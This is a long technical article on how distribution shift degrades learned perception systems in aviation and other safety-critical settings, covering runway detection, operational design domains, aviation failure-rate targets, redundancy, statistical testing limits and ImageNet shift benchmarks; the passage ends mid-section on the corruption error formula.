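# Neural network perception under changed operating conditions: reliability targets, measured degradation and bounds in aviation and other safety-critical work

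## What changes between training and operation

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters, which a computer sets using examples whose correct answers people already know. Engineers use these networks to interpret camera images and other sensor data in aircraft, cars, drones and medical devices. A learned perception system is any system that uses a trained network to estimate something about the world from such data, such as where a runway is or whether a photograph of a retina shows disease.

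The training examples come from particular places, cameras and weather conditions, and in service the system receives inputs from others. Distribution shift is the difference between the statistical distribution of the training data (which inputs occur, and how often) and that of the data in use. A network's error rate usually rises as this difference grows. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) lists this among the differences between learned systems and conventional aviation software. In a paper for the civil aviation directors of Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) warned that learned systems may be sensitive to changes in operating context and data quality.

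### From training image to landing

A vision-based landing system works out an aircraft's position from images taken by a camera in its nose. *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (Cappi, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes a design with three stages. First, a detector network draws a box around the runway in the image. Software crops the image to that box, and the second stage locates the runway's four corners. The third stage computes the aircraft's position and attitude from the corners' positions in the image, using ordinary geometry and no machine learning. The aircraft or its pilot uses the result to steer.

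From several kilometres away, the runway may be less than ten pixels wide. Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) note in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* that an error of more than two pixels in locating one of its corners can move the aircraft's computed position by hundreds of metres, mostly along the line of approach.

Training the detector requires many runway images with the correct box attached. Open collections of real landing footage are scarce, so Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues generated about 110,000 synthetic images for *LARD 2.0* (2026). They placed a virtual camera at random points on the approach to runways at 260 airports and rendered the view in satellite-image viewers and flight simulators. Software labelled each image automatically, using the camera's position and the coordinates of the runway's corners to compute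 where the corners fell in the picture. All the images show good weather, partly because some of the image sources cannot render night or bad weather.

In each training step, the computer runs a batch of images through the network, compares each predicted box with the correct one, measures the mismatch as a single number (the loss) and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the loss. After many thousands of steps, the engineers freeze the parameters and use the network on images from a real camera.

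### One condition at a time

Write X for the image and Y for the correct answer. The joint probability P(X, Y) gives how often each pairing of image and answer occurs, and *Shift Happens* (2021) defines dataset shift as any change in it. The joint probability splits into factors in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X) = P(Y) · P(X | Y)

The common types of shift differ in which factor moves.

Haze between the aircraft and the runway makes the image paler and reduces contrast at the runway's edges, but the correct bounding box stays the same. This is covariate shift, in which P(X) changes while P(Y | X) stays fixed. Low sun that washes out part of the frame and dirt on the lens also cause it. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) sorts the causes into changes in external conditions and sensor failures. *Shift Happens* points out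 that covariate shift would cause no avoidable errors in a classifier that already gave the best possible answer for every input. Real networks only approximate that answer, and the approximation is good mainly for the kinds of images that were plentiful in training.

At an airport absent from the training images, the shift is again covariate if only the surrounding terrain looks different. If the runway markings have an unfamiliar pattern, the content of the scene has changed, which is semantic shift. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian detector trained in summer that encounters people in winter clothes. The distinction matters in practice because noise filtering or a backup sensor can help with haze but not with an unfamiliar kind of object.

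A runway detector whose only category is "runway" may draw a perfect box around a runway with a fuel truck parked on it. That output is correct by the standard of the detector's training, but an aircraft that relied on it alone would hit the truck. Ferreira and colleagues reserve the word "novelty" for objects that fit none of the network's categories. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) counts novel objects under semantic shift, which is the simpler usage.

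Sometimes only the frequency of each case changes. This is prior probability shift, or label shift, in which P(Y) changes while P(X | Y) stays fixed. Suppose a detector finds the runway in 99% of images that contain one and reports a runway in 1% of images that don't (these numbers are invented). In a test set of 1,000 images, 900 of them with a runway, it makes 891 correct detections and one false one. If the camera comes on earlier in the flight, so that only 100 images in 1,000 contain a runway, it makes 99 correct detections and nine false ones. The share of detections that are false rises from one in 892 to one in 12, although the network performs as well as before on each kind of image. If engineers know the new frequencies, they can correct a classifier's output probabilities with Bayes' theorem, so this is one of the easier shifts to correct.

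A harder case is concept shift, in which the correct answer for the same input changes, so P(Y | X) changes. Airports with parallel runways supply about 64% of the images in the LARD 2.0 collection, and one image may contain two or three runways. Nothing in the image shows which one the aircraft should land on. Valentin and colleagues had to add a small coloured square to the corner of such images to identify the target runway, using red for left, blue for right and green for centre. Without such a cue, an air traffic controller who moves the flight from the left runway to the right one changes the correct answer without changing the image. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) describes a well-known medical case. After 2020, a patchy pattern on a chest X-ray that doctors would earlier have labelled bacterial pneumonia might instead be COVID-19.

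These types are idealisations, and several can occur together. In a system's first winter at a northern airport, the changes in a single week could include haze and low sun, snowploughs beside the runway, and a different mix of runways in use. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) notes that the standard definitions hold some distributions fixed but do not specify whether the others change, and that the literature often leaves this unstated.

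### Why a trained network fails on changed inputs

The loss depends only on whether the output matches the label, so training strengthens any feature that improves the match on the training images. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, call a feature a shortcut if it works on data like the training data but fails on other data. For example, cows in photographs usually stand on grass, so a network can identify most of them by detecting grass and then fail to recognize a cow on a beach.

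Geirhos and colleagues isolated the mechanism in a toy experiment. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons on pictures where stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when they broke the link between shape and position. At least three rules fit the training pictures: classify by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or by location. A person would pick shape, but the data gave no reason to prefer it, and this network learned to use location. A convolutional network, the type long standard for images, could not have taken this shortcut, so the design of a network matters too.

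Geirhos and colleagues describe the same failure in a pneumonia detector for X-rays, which worked on scans from the hospitals in its training data but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. The detector had learned to identify the hospital almost perfectly, for instance from a metal token that appeared on the scan, and its predictions relied largely on that hospital's pneumonia rate.

Training can lead a network to favour a feature that is easy to extract over one that predicts the label better. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) showed this in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, using artificial datasets with two features. They varied separately how well each feature predicted the label and how easily a network could extract it. Linear models were relatively unbiased, but adding a single hidden layer of standard nonlinear units, which gives about the simplest nonlinear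 network one can build, was enough to tilt the model towards the easier feature at the expense of the more predictive one.

Valentin and colleagues measured how much a runway network relies on such features by decomposing its internal signals into 512 recurring patterns. They classed a pattern as "content" if it appeared about equally often in images from all four of their sources, and as "style" if it was concentrated in one or two, as a simulator's colour palette would be. Content accounted for 82% of the output stage's reliance and style for 18%. This is encouraging, but the measure did not explain the difference in accuracy between this network and a second one that was not pretrained on general images. The second network scored 80% for content but had a median test error of 3.2 pixels, compared with 1.9 for the first. Also, the LARD collection holds only good-weather scenes, so a feature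 that works only in clear air could appear equally often in all four sources and count as content.

Even a network that used no shortcuts and relied only on the runway's edges and markings would have trouble in haze, because faint edges produce weaker internal signals than the later layers received during training. Training constrained the network's output only for images similar to the training images, so the output that the frozen parameters give for other images may be wrong.

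Valentin and colleagues' network divides the image into 256 patches, assigns each patch a weight, scales the weights to add up to one, and returns the weighted average of the patch positions as the location of a corner. This calculation produces a coordinate for any image, even one of open sea. Unless engineers add a separate check (a runtime monitor), later geometric calculations will convert that coordinate into an aircraft position.

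### What a held-out test measures

Developers usually estimate a network's error by setting aside part of the data before training and testing on that part afterwards. They use separate data because a network can fit the peculiarities of its training images. The generalisation gap is the difference between a network's error on the data used to develop it and its expected error on new data from the same distribution. This gap can be large. In the runway network of Valentin and colleagues, the mean corner error was 1.6 pixels on training images and 4.4 pixels on test images.

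But the set-aside images usually come from the same source as the training images, as Lohn (2020) notes in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, and some of the images a system receives in operation do not. The star-and-moon network would have passed any test of this kind, however large. A system's error rate in operation is the average of its error rates in each condition, weighted by how often each condition occurs. Suppose a detector errs on 1% of clear images and 40% of hazy ones, and that 5% of images in service are hazy. Its error rate in service is then 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 40%, or 2.95%. A test set without hazy images would put the error rate at about 1%, and adding more clear images would make that estimate more precise but no closer to 2.95%.

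Careful developers split their data in ways that make the test harder. Dario and colleagues divided their development images by runway, because images of the same runway are so similar that a random split would put near-duplicates of training images in the validation set. Bougacha and colleagues kept about half of their airports for testing. Such splits measure performance at unfamiliar airports, but only with the same rendering tools and in the same fine weather. Measuring performance in haze or with a dirty lens requires collecting or simulating images with those conditions. Aviation has long held that testing alone is not sufficient. Valentin and colleagues note that the software standard DO-178C treats testing as only one part of verification.

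### The operational design domain and two other sets

Since nobody can test a network on everything, engineers state where it is meant to work. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of operating conditions under which a system is designed to function. The idea comes from a standard for automated cars. EASA adapted it to the learned component inside a larger system, as Cappi and colleagues explain. Their own ODD for the landing system requires that

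- the aircraft is between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from its aiming point on the runway, on a descent path of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees and within 4 degrees of the centreline, with limits on pitch, roll and yaw;
- the runway has the standard striped threshold marking and is fully visible;
- the aircraft is in the approach cone of only one runway.

An operational design domain (ODD) describes the conditions in which an aircraft operates, but the network receives only pixels. Someone has to translate "mist" into ranges of contrast and brightness, and the aircraft's position into the places where a runway can appear in the image. Stefani and colleagues (2026) say that an ODD is often just a list, and they see a fundamental engineering gap between writing one and showing that tests have covered it.

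An image may be inside or outside the ODD. It may be in-distribution, meaning that it comes from the same distribution as the training data, or out-of-distribution (OOD). The network may handle it correctly or incorrectly. These properties can occur in any combination, so there are eight cases. The table gives an invented example of each for a detector whose ODD also requires clear daylight.

| Inside the ODD | In-distribution | Handled correctly | Example |
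|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | Clear noon approach to a typical runway |
| yes | yes | no | A similar approach, but the box cuts off a corner |
| yes | no | yes | First desert airport, clear sky, good box |
| yes | no | no | Clear sky, snow on the fields, runway missed |
| no | yes | yes | Approach too steep for the ODD, but common in the training set |
| no | yes | no | The same steep approach, poor box |
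| no | no | yes | Thin haze, good box |
| no | no | no | Thick fog, no box |

The mismatches are common in practice. When Dario and colleagues checked the 12,212 training images of the first LARD collection against an ODD much like that of Cappi and colleagues, only about 64% lay inside it. They trained a detector on only those images and tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of other runways. It failed on about 20% of them, under a strict standard that required the predicted and true boxes to overlap by 70%. In their results, the failure rate was roughly 20% for images taken from inside the approach cone and 22% for those from outside, though they do not make this comparison themselves. So in this experiment, which varied the aircraft's position and attitude but not the weather, knowing that an image was inside the ODD barely helped predict whether the detector was right.

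The boundary between in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs is not sharp. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, brightened a standard set of small photographs step by step and found that a classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4%, 55.2% and then 37.9%. The step at which the images became out-of-distribution is a matter of choice. After the first step, the classifier was still right about four in five images, so a rule that rejected them all would mostly discard correct answers. The set of images a network handles correctly is more sharply defined, but it is specific to that network, and drawing its boundary would require the right answer for every possible image.

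### Robustness, reliability, resilience and the work domain

Robustness is how well performance holds when inputs or conditions change. A detector that errs on 10% of images in clear air and 11% in haze is robust, but it performs poorly in both. Reliability is the probability of performing a required function without failure, under stated conditions, for a stated time or number of uses. A detector that almost never errs in clear air but fails in fog can be highly reliable if the stated conditions exclude fog and something prevents the aircraft from using it there. Aviation reliability figures are very demanding, and they can only be interpreted together with their stated conditions.

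Both terms can describe a component. Lohn points out that a whole system can be more reliable than its parts if it has redundant parts that fail independently, or if a person can step in. Independence is difficult to achieve because one bank of fog can make two cameras fail at once (a common-cause failure).

Lohn argues for designing systems that are resilient despite failure-prone AI components. Assessing that resilience requires looking beyond the component to what human factors specialists call the work domain, the whole setting in which a task is done, including its purposes, equipment, people and constraints. For a landing, the purpose is to bring the aircraft and everyone in it safely onto the runway. The equipment includes the camera and its network, radio landing aids and runway lights. The people are pilots and controllers, and the constraints include fuel, weather and other traffic.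 The work domain is resilient if it can keep meeting its purposes when a component fails or conditions leave the expected range. For example, if haze makes the detector fail, the work domain still meets its purpose if the crew notices, climbs away and lands by radio guidance.

The same network can be tolerable in one work domain and dangerous in another. Cappi and colleagues envisage a future cockpit in which a vision-based system would relieve a single pilot, who may not manage every task in the last phase of a landing. Removing the second pilot does not change the detector's error rate, but it removes one of the people who might have caught an error.

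## Aviation failure rates applied to an image classifier

In 2020, Lohn compared the error rates of the best image classifiers with the failure rates that engineers accept in aircraft, cars and industrial plants. An image classifier is a network that assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of categories. Lohn argued that even on images from the same distribution as the training data, classifiers made errors orders of magnitude more often than regulators normally accept in a safety-critical system. He therefore thought critics were too generous when they called such networks brittle, as they often did, meaning that the networks work well within some limits and fail outside them.

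### What aviation tolerates

Aviation regulators set how often a failure may happen according to how bad its consequences are. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) on the safety rules for large aircraft, sorts failure conditions into five classes. A failure condition is an effect on the aircraft or on people, caused by any combination of broken parts and human mistakes. Its rate is the number of times it is expected to occur over the working lives of all aircraft of the type, divided by the total hours they fly. The last column of the table is calculated for a network that processes ten images a second, assuming that every error causes the failure condition.

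| Class | Typical effect | Highest average rate allowed | Images per error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | no limit | no limit |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 flight hours | 36 million |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 flight hours | 3.6 billion |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, serious or fatal injury to a few people | 1 in 10 million flight hours | 360 billion |
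| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion flight hours | 36 trillion |

The target rates are order-of-magnitude figures. When an applicant calculates a failure rate, the FAA may accept a result up to twice the target for a major failure condition and up to three times the target for a hazardous or catastrophic one. It does not ask for a calculation for minor conditions.

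Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments* traces the figure of one in a billion to accident statistics from the 1970s, when aircraft worldwide had about four accidents per million hours. Aircraft systems were assumed to cause a tenth of these, or four per 10 million hours, and the objective for the future became less than one per 10 million hours. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, if a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, each is allowed a hundredth of that total, or one in a billion hours.

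These rates apply to functions of the aircraft, such as guidance on final approach, not to the software itself. DO-178C warns that engineers cannot quantify the likelihood of a software error as they do for random hardware failures. Developers instead follow a process whose rigour depends on how severe the effects of a malfunction could be. Lohn quotes the warning and admits that reading the standards' levels simply as tolerable failure rates does the standards a disservice. He still reads them that way because AI designers need a rough idea of the size of the problem.

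IEC 61508, a standard for electronic safety systems in any industry, has four safety integrity levels. For a function that works continuously, the levels limit failures per hour. Level 1 requires fewer than one failure per 100,000 hours, and each further level is ten times stricter, up to one per 100 million hours at level 4. For a function that is rarely used, such as an emergency shutdown, the levels limit failures per use, from one in 10 at level 1 to one in 10,000 at level 4.

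A landing system fits neither unit perfectly because it runs continuously, but only for the last few minutes of a flight. The FAA normally calculates the probability of a failure condition for a typical flight and divides it by the length of that flight. For two-hour flights, a limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours therefore allows one in 500 million landings.

### Ten images a second

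The classifiers Lohn had in mind competed on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. In 2020, the best networks' top-1 accuracy (how often their first answer was correct) was in the high 80% range, and their top-5 accuracy (how often the correct category was among their first five answers) was in the high 90% range. By 2023, the best published top-1 accuracy had passed 91%.

On the per-use scale, an error rate of a few per cent reaches level 1, the lowest. The hourly scale is much harder to meet. Aviation allows at most one failure per thousand hours, even for a minor condition. A camera system that processes ten images a second processes 36 million in that time, so it could make only one error in 36 million images, an accuracy of about 99.999997%. A classifier that gets one image in 100 wrong could meet this limit only by processing no more than one image every ten hours.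 The lowest level in the car industry's standard is a thousand times stricter than the aviation limit.

Later progress on ImageNet hardly affects the comparison. At this speed, a network with 91% accuracy makes 3,240 errors an hour. At 99.9%, which would be a remarkable score, it would make 36 an hour, still 36,000 times the target rate.

Lohn concedes that one error in a million may be an unfair goal for a classifier that has to recognise so many kinds of object. A runway detector has a much narrower task, but the one Dario and colleagues trained failed on about a fifth of its test images under their strict standard, so a narrow task is not enough by itself to reach that rate.

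### From a wrong frame to a failed landing

The weak point in this arithmetic is that it treats an error as a failure. Aviation's rates are for effects on an aircraft, and if a network classifies ten images a second, one wrong result will usually have no effect, because the software that receives the network's output can discard a result that disagrees with those from neighbouring images. O'Brien, Goble and colleagues (2019), in *Dependable Neural Networks for Safety Critical Tasks*, therefore count harmful failures separately from failures that only leave a task undone. They tested a network that moved a simulated robot arm towards a goal while an obstacle crossed its path. In 4.18% of the runs the arm failed to reach the goal but hit nothing, and in 5.47% it hit the obstacle. They then limited the distance of the goals given to the same network, and collisions fell to 0.007%.

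Suppose that a landing system processes ten images per second and fails only if ten in a row are wrong. Suppose also that the network errs on 1% of images and that the errors are independent. The probability that ten particular images are all wrong is 0.01^10, or 10^-20. Such a run could start at any of 36,000 images in an hour, so the system would fail less than once in 10^15 hours. Under these assumptions, a rather poor network would beat the strictest target in aviation by a factor of more than a million.

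This result is not credible because errors in successive images are not independent. An airliner on approach covers about seven metres in a tenth of a second. From three kilometres away, that makes the runway look about 0.2% larger, while the haze, the angle of the sun and the dirt on the lens stay the same. If the network misses the runway in one image, it will probably miss it in the next. In the extreme case, the network gets either every image in an approach right or every image wrong. Discarding isolated errors then has no effect, and a 1% error rate means that one approach in 100 fails, whereas the catastrophic class allows one in 500 million.

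Real systems lie somewhere between these extremes, and a designer cannot tell where from accuracy per image. Lohn's 2.8 errors per hundred million is therefore too strict as a requirement on single images. A designer needs to know how often errors last long enough to matter, and a benchmark of unrelated photographs does not measure this. The problem is harder when the network steers the aircraft, because a wrong output also changes the images the camera captures next.

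### Two cameras in the same fog

Engineers usually build a reliable system from less reliable parts by using redundancy. Under the car safety standard ISO 26262, for example, they can build a function of the highest safety level, D, from two level B components if the components are sufficiently independent.

A landing system might have two channels, each with its own camera and network, and need only one correct answer to land safely. If each channel fails on one approach in 10,000 and the failures are independent, the pair fails on one approach in 100 million. But if a tenth of each channel's failures come from a shared cause, such as fog, that cause alone makes the pair fail on one approach in 100,000. The remaining failures coincide only about once in 120 million approaches. The pair is then about a thousand times less reliable than if all failures were independent, and a third camera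 would not help, because the fog would affect it too.

When two channels disagree, the software can detect an error but can't determine which answer is right, so designers often use three channels and a majority vote. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, calculated how often such a vote fails for conventional programs. If three versions of a program each fail on one run in a million, and they fail independently, a majority is wrong about three times in a trillion runs. At one run a second, that is about one failure in 100 million hours. Without independence, the rate could be anywhere from zero to about one failure in 100 hours.

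John Knight and Nancy Leveson had already tested the assumption of independence, in an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe. They ran 27 separately written versions of the same program on a million inputs. The versions failed on an average of 0.07% of the inputs, and far more of their failures coincided than would be expected if they were independent. Networks trained on the same images seem more exposed to this problem, since a condition missing from the images is missing for all of them. Lohn points to a similar risk across a fleet, where every aircraft may carry an identical network. Human operators differ from one another, which gives some protection against all of them making the same mistake.

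Testing is a poor way to show that programs fail independently. Butler and Finelli give the example of programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours. A hundred years of testing would probably show no joint failure, so the testers might conclude that the programs were independent and overestimate the system's reliability by a factor of several hundred.

The FAA treats any set of failures that the applicant cannot show to be independent as a single failure, and no single failure may have a catastrophic result, regardless of its probability. Its examples of shared causes include events outside the aircraft and a faulty sensor that feeds several systems. If the same fog can blind two cameras, the loss of both would therefore count as a single failure. If that loss could be catastrophic, the designer needs another source of guidance that works in fog,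 such as a radio landing aid.

### How much testing a low failure rate needs

Suppose that a network has an error rate p and that a tester runs it on n independent images. The probability that it makes no error is (1 − p)^n. To find the error rate at which a perfect score would be only 5% likely, set this equal to 0.05 and take logarithms:

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After n images without an error, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 3/n, because a higher rate would have made an error-free result less than 5% likely.

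A perfect score on ImageNet's standard validation set of 50,000 images would therefore show only that the error rate was below about one in 17,000. Showing that it was below one in 36 million would require about 108 million independent images, all classified correctly. That is roughly a thousand times the size of LARD 2.0, a collection of synthetic runway images. If the classifier made a single error, the test would need about 171 million images.

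At ten images a second, 108 million images is only 3,000 hours of video, but the images are not independent observations. If each approach lasts three minutes, the video covers 60,000 approaches, and the images within each one are nearly identical. If each approach counts as one observation, 3,000 hours without a failure show only that fewer than one approach in 20,000 fails. Every image also needs a label more reliable than the network's answer, or labelling mistakes will far outnumber the network errors that the test is meant to detect. A simulator can produce any number of correctly labelled images, but their distribution differs from that of images in service.

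For a catastrophic failure condition, the same rule requires 3 billion hours without a failure. A thousand aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take a thousand years to accumulate them. Butler and Finelli reached similar figures by a different calculation. For a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, testers with a single copy would wait more than a million years on average to see one failure, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

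Faster testing helps when a system rarely receives inputs. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a month and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, testing takes only 16 days. But flight controls receive ten or more inputs a second, so testing at that speed would save no time. A computer can process stored images much faster than a camera records them, so testing a perception network is limited by the supply of independent, correctly labelled images rather than by computing time.

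Another approach was to correct faults as testing revealed them and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with the records of an earlier experiment. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% after the first correction to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend had continued, the program would have needed 23 corrections to meet the ten-hour target, and finding the last of those faults would have taken about 340,000 years. A network may not improve this steadily, because retraining can change its answers on any image, including those it used to get right. Tests of the old version are therefore weak evidence about the new one.

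Also in 1993, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached the same conclusion, that no available method could demonstrate the extremely high dependability some software needs. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* cites their paper and points out that IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at level 4, even though the standard acknowledges that such reliability is hard to demonstrate that way. Littlewood writes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the reliability levels anyone can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest".

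Conventional avionics software is therefore in service without anyone having shown statistically that it fails less than once in a billion hours. Where exhaustive testing is impossible, the FAA accepts development assurance, meaning planned activities to find and correct errors in the requirements, design and code. Lohn's comparison leaves this out and applies to networks a failure rate that nobody has measured for the software already flying. However, engineers can review that software's requirements and code line by line, which they cannot do in the same way with a network's parameters.

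### A statistical certificate

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes basing the certification of neural networks mainly on measurement. A public authority first sets a maximum failure probability and a range of disturbances, such as glare, lens scratches and electronic noise. A tester then takes an image that the network classifies correctly, makes many randomly disturbed copies of it, and records the highest score that the network gives to any wrong category for each copy. If these scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), perhaps after a mathematical transformation, the tester can calculate from the curve how often the network would misclassify such copies, even if it misclassified none in the sample. The tester repeats this for many images, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error.

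The method is attractive because assuming a bell curve removes the need to wait for failures. Levy and Perl report that on small networks for aircraft collision avoidance, the estimates came within 1% of the exact values and took under 16 minutes instead of hours. In another check, on text with random typing errors, the estimates were within 0.17 percentage points of the truth. That error is small for a network that failed on about 5% of inputs, but it is 1.7 million times one in a billion. A probability of one in a billion lies six standard deviations from the centre of a bell curve. A sample of ordinary size contains no observations that far out, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve.

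The margin for sampling error causes a further problem. It comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far the average of a sample can stray from the true average. For a margin t and a probability α of being wrong, the inequality requires a sample of

n = ln(1/α) / (2t²)

Levy and Perl note that a developer can use Hoeffding's inequality to calculate in advance how many images are needed to certify a failure rate of one in a billion with 99% confidence. The inequality requires about 2.3 billion billion images, even if the estimated failure rate is zero for every image. The zero-failure rule requires 4.6 billion at the same confidence. Hoeffding's inequality, which Levy and Perl describe as notoriously conservative, requires more because its sample size grows with the square of 1/t, where t is the margin between the average estimated failure rate and the target. For a target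 of one in 1,000, it requires about 2.3 million images, which is expensive but possible.

Levy and Perl's worked example, an emergency braking system for cars, also mixes units by comparing a limit of one in a billion per hour of operation with a probability per disturbed image. At ten images a second, one error in a billion images is about one error every 28,000 hours. The procedure starts only from images that the network classifies correctly, so the total excludes the network's errors on undisturbed images. The example contains no measurements, so it illustrates the procedure without testing it. Levy and Perl state that the certificate covers only the disturbances tested and becomes invalid if conditions in service move outside them.

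### A tolerable rate for each condition

For those conditions, Lohn suggests adding a third set of levels to the failure rates per hour and per use, with a tolerable failure rate for each degree of departure from the training data. The degrees might run from "In-Distribution" through "Near-Distribution" and "Somewhat OOD" to "Very Far OOD". Certifiers would estimate how often the system will encounter each degree in service and decide what performance to require at each.

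He takes the car standard as his template. Under that standard, engineers rate each hazard for severity, exposure (how often the situation arises) and controllability (whether the driver can cope). For a life-threatening failure that the driver can't control, the required level is D if the situation is common, and it drops to C, B and then A as the situation becomes rarer.

At aviation's rates, a rare condition can dominate the weighted average that gives a network's error rate in service. Suppose that a detector errs on one image in a million in clear weather and one in 100 in fog, and that fog makes up 0.1% of the images in service:

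0.999 × 0.000001 + 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.000011

The overall error rate is about 1.1 in 100,000, and fog causes 91% of the errors. Cutting the detector's error rate in fog by a factor of ten would reduce the overall rate by 82%, compared with 8% for the same improvement in clear weather.

An overall target can also be converted into a target for each condition. Suppose that the target is one error in a million overall and that certifiers allow half of those errors to occur in fog. The tolerable error rate in fog is then half of one in a million divided by 0.001, the fraction of images taken in fog, or one in 2,000. In clear weather it is about one in 2 million. By the zero-failure rule, demonstrating the fog rate takes 6,000 independent foggy images without an error, and demonstrating the clear-weather rate takes 6 million clear ones. A tester who collected images as they came would need about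 6 million to obtain 6,000 in fog, whereas testing by condition lets engineers collect the foggy ones deliberately.

O'Brien and colleagues tested this kind of weighting on their simulated robot. They ran the network in 100,000 scenarios and divided these into 1,000 groups by the obstacle's speed and starting time and the goal's position. They used each group's results to predict how the network would perform under four new mixes of the same scenarios. Their predictions came within 2 percentage points of the observed results. This supports the method for coarse estimates, but an error of that size would hide the difference between one failure in 100 and one in a million.

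Perception is harder than the robot's task because three numbers described nearly everything that affected the robot's success, whereas "fog" covers many different images, only some of which a network will handle. O'Brien and colleagues leave this problem to future work. Their method also requires at least one test in every group, so it gives no estimate for untested conditions.

A level on Lohn's scale such as "Somewhat OOD" is too broad to have a single failure rate. Distance between distributions can be measured mathematically, but two images equally far from the training data may not be equally hard for a network. In Lohn's experiment with degraded images, different networks lost accuracy at different rates under the same degradation. Engineers would therefore need to measure each network separately in fog, in low sun and with a dirty lens.

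Aviation rules also limit how far the rarity of a condition can excuse a failure. The FAA does not normally accept that a catastrophic result of a single failure is extremely improbable. It makes an exception if the failure is physically implausible, or if the result requires outside conditions that are extremely remote, expected no more than about once in 10 million flight hours. Fog is far too common to qualify. People on board during a foggy approach face the error rate in fog, not the average rate, and the fog also hides the runway from the pilot, who might otherwise notice the mistake.

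## How far accuracy falls on shifted image benchmarks

Before setting a tolerable error rate for fog or a new make of camera, a certifier needs to know how much accuracy a network loses under that condition. Researchers measured many such losses between 2019 and 2021, mostly on image classifiers. The networks they tested are now old and the scores are out of date, but the methods and their pitfalls apply equally to a runway detector.

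### New photographs from the old recipe

The mildest shift comes from repeating a test as exactly as possible. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019) followed ImageNet's original instructions to build a second test set, ImageNetV2. They collected candidate photographs uploaded to the website Flickr at about the same time as the originals, and paid online workers to select those that showed the named object. At least ten workers judged each photograph, and the fraction who selected it is its selection frequency. For each of the 1,000 categories, the researchers then chose ten photographs whose selection frequencies matched those of the original images, giving 10,000 images in total.

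Every network did worse on the new test, which used fresh photographs, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best one fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, which started the deep learning boom, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. Chance could account for only about one point in a set of this size. Years of tuning against the old test images does not appear to explain the drop either. If tuning had inflated the scores, the newest networks would have gained little on the new test, but each extra point on the old test came with about 1.1 extra points on the new one.

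That left the possibility that the new photographs were slightly harder. Recht and colleagues drew two more test sets from the same pool of candidates, and all three sets had correct labels. When they accepted only photographs that at least 70% of the workers had picked, the average drop in accuracy shrank from 11.8 points to 3.2. When they took the ten most-picked photographs in each category, the networks scored 2.1 points higher than on the original test.

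Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found that matching new images to the originals by score had made ImageNetV2 harder. Ten workers give only a rough estimate of how recognisable a photograph is. The original ImageNet images had already passed a quality filter, whereas the new candidates came from a pool with many poor ones, so a candidate's high score was more likely to overstate how recognisable it was. The researchers compare this to flipping fair coins ten times each and keeping those that land heads every time, which gives the same count of heads as two-headed coins would even though the coins are fair.

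When Engstrom and colleagues showed each image to 40 workers, the average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones. After they corrected for the bias, 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the original 11.7-point loss remained unexplained. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) mentions that the two sets may also differ in how many photographs fit several labels, which could contribute to the loss. A classifier that answers "desk" for a picture of a desk with a computer on it is marked wrong if the label is "computer".

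Most of the field's best-known accuracy drop probably came from how people selected the images. Image selection could easily distort runway detection scores too. If annotators discard every frame in which they struggle to find the runway's corners, the detector's score rises even though the detector is no better.

### Fifteen kinds of damage at five strengths

A more controlled method is to damage existing photographs by a known amount. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) created ImageNet-C by applying 15 types of corruption to ImageNet's validation images, each at five levels of severity. The types fall into four groups: noise, blur, weather (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and digital effects such as heavy compression. Developers are supposed to test on ImageNet-C without having trained on its corruptions.

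Some corruptions are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich express each result relative to AlexNet's. Write E(s, c) for a network's error rate under corruption c at severity s, and A(s, c) for AlexNet's. The corruption error adds up the five severities:

CE(c) = Σ E(s, c) / Σ A(s, c)

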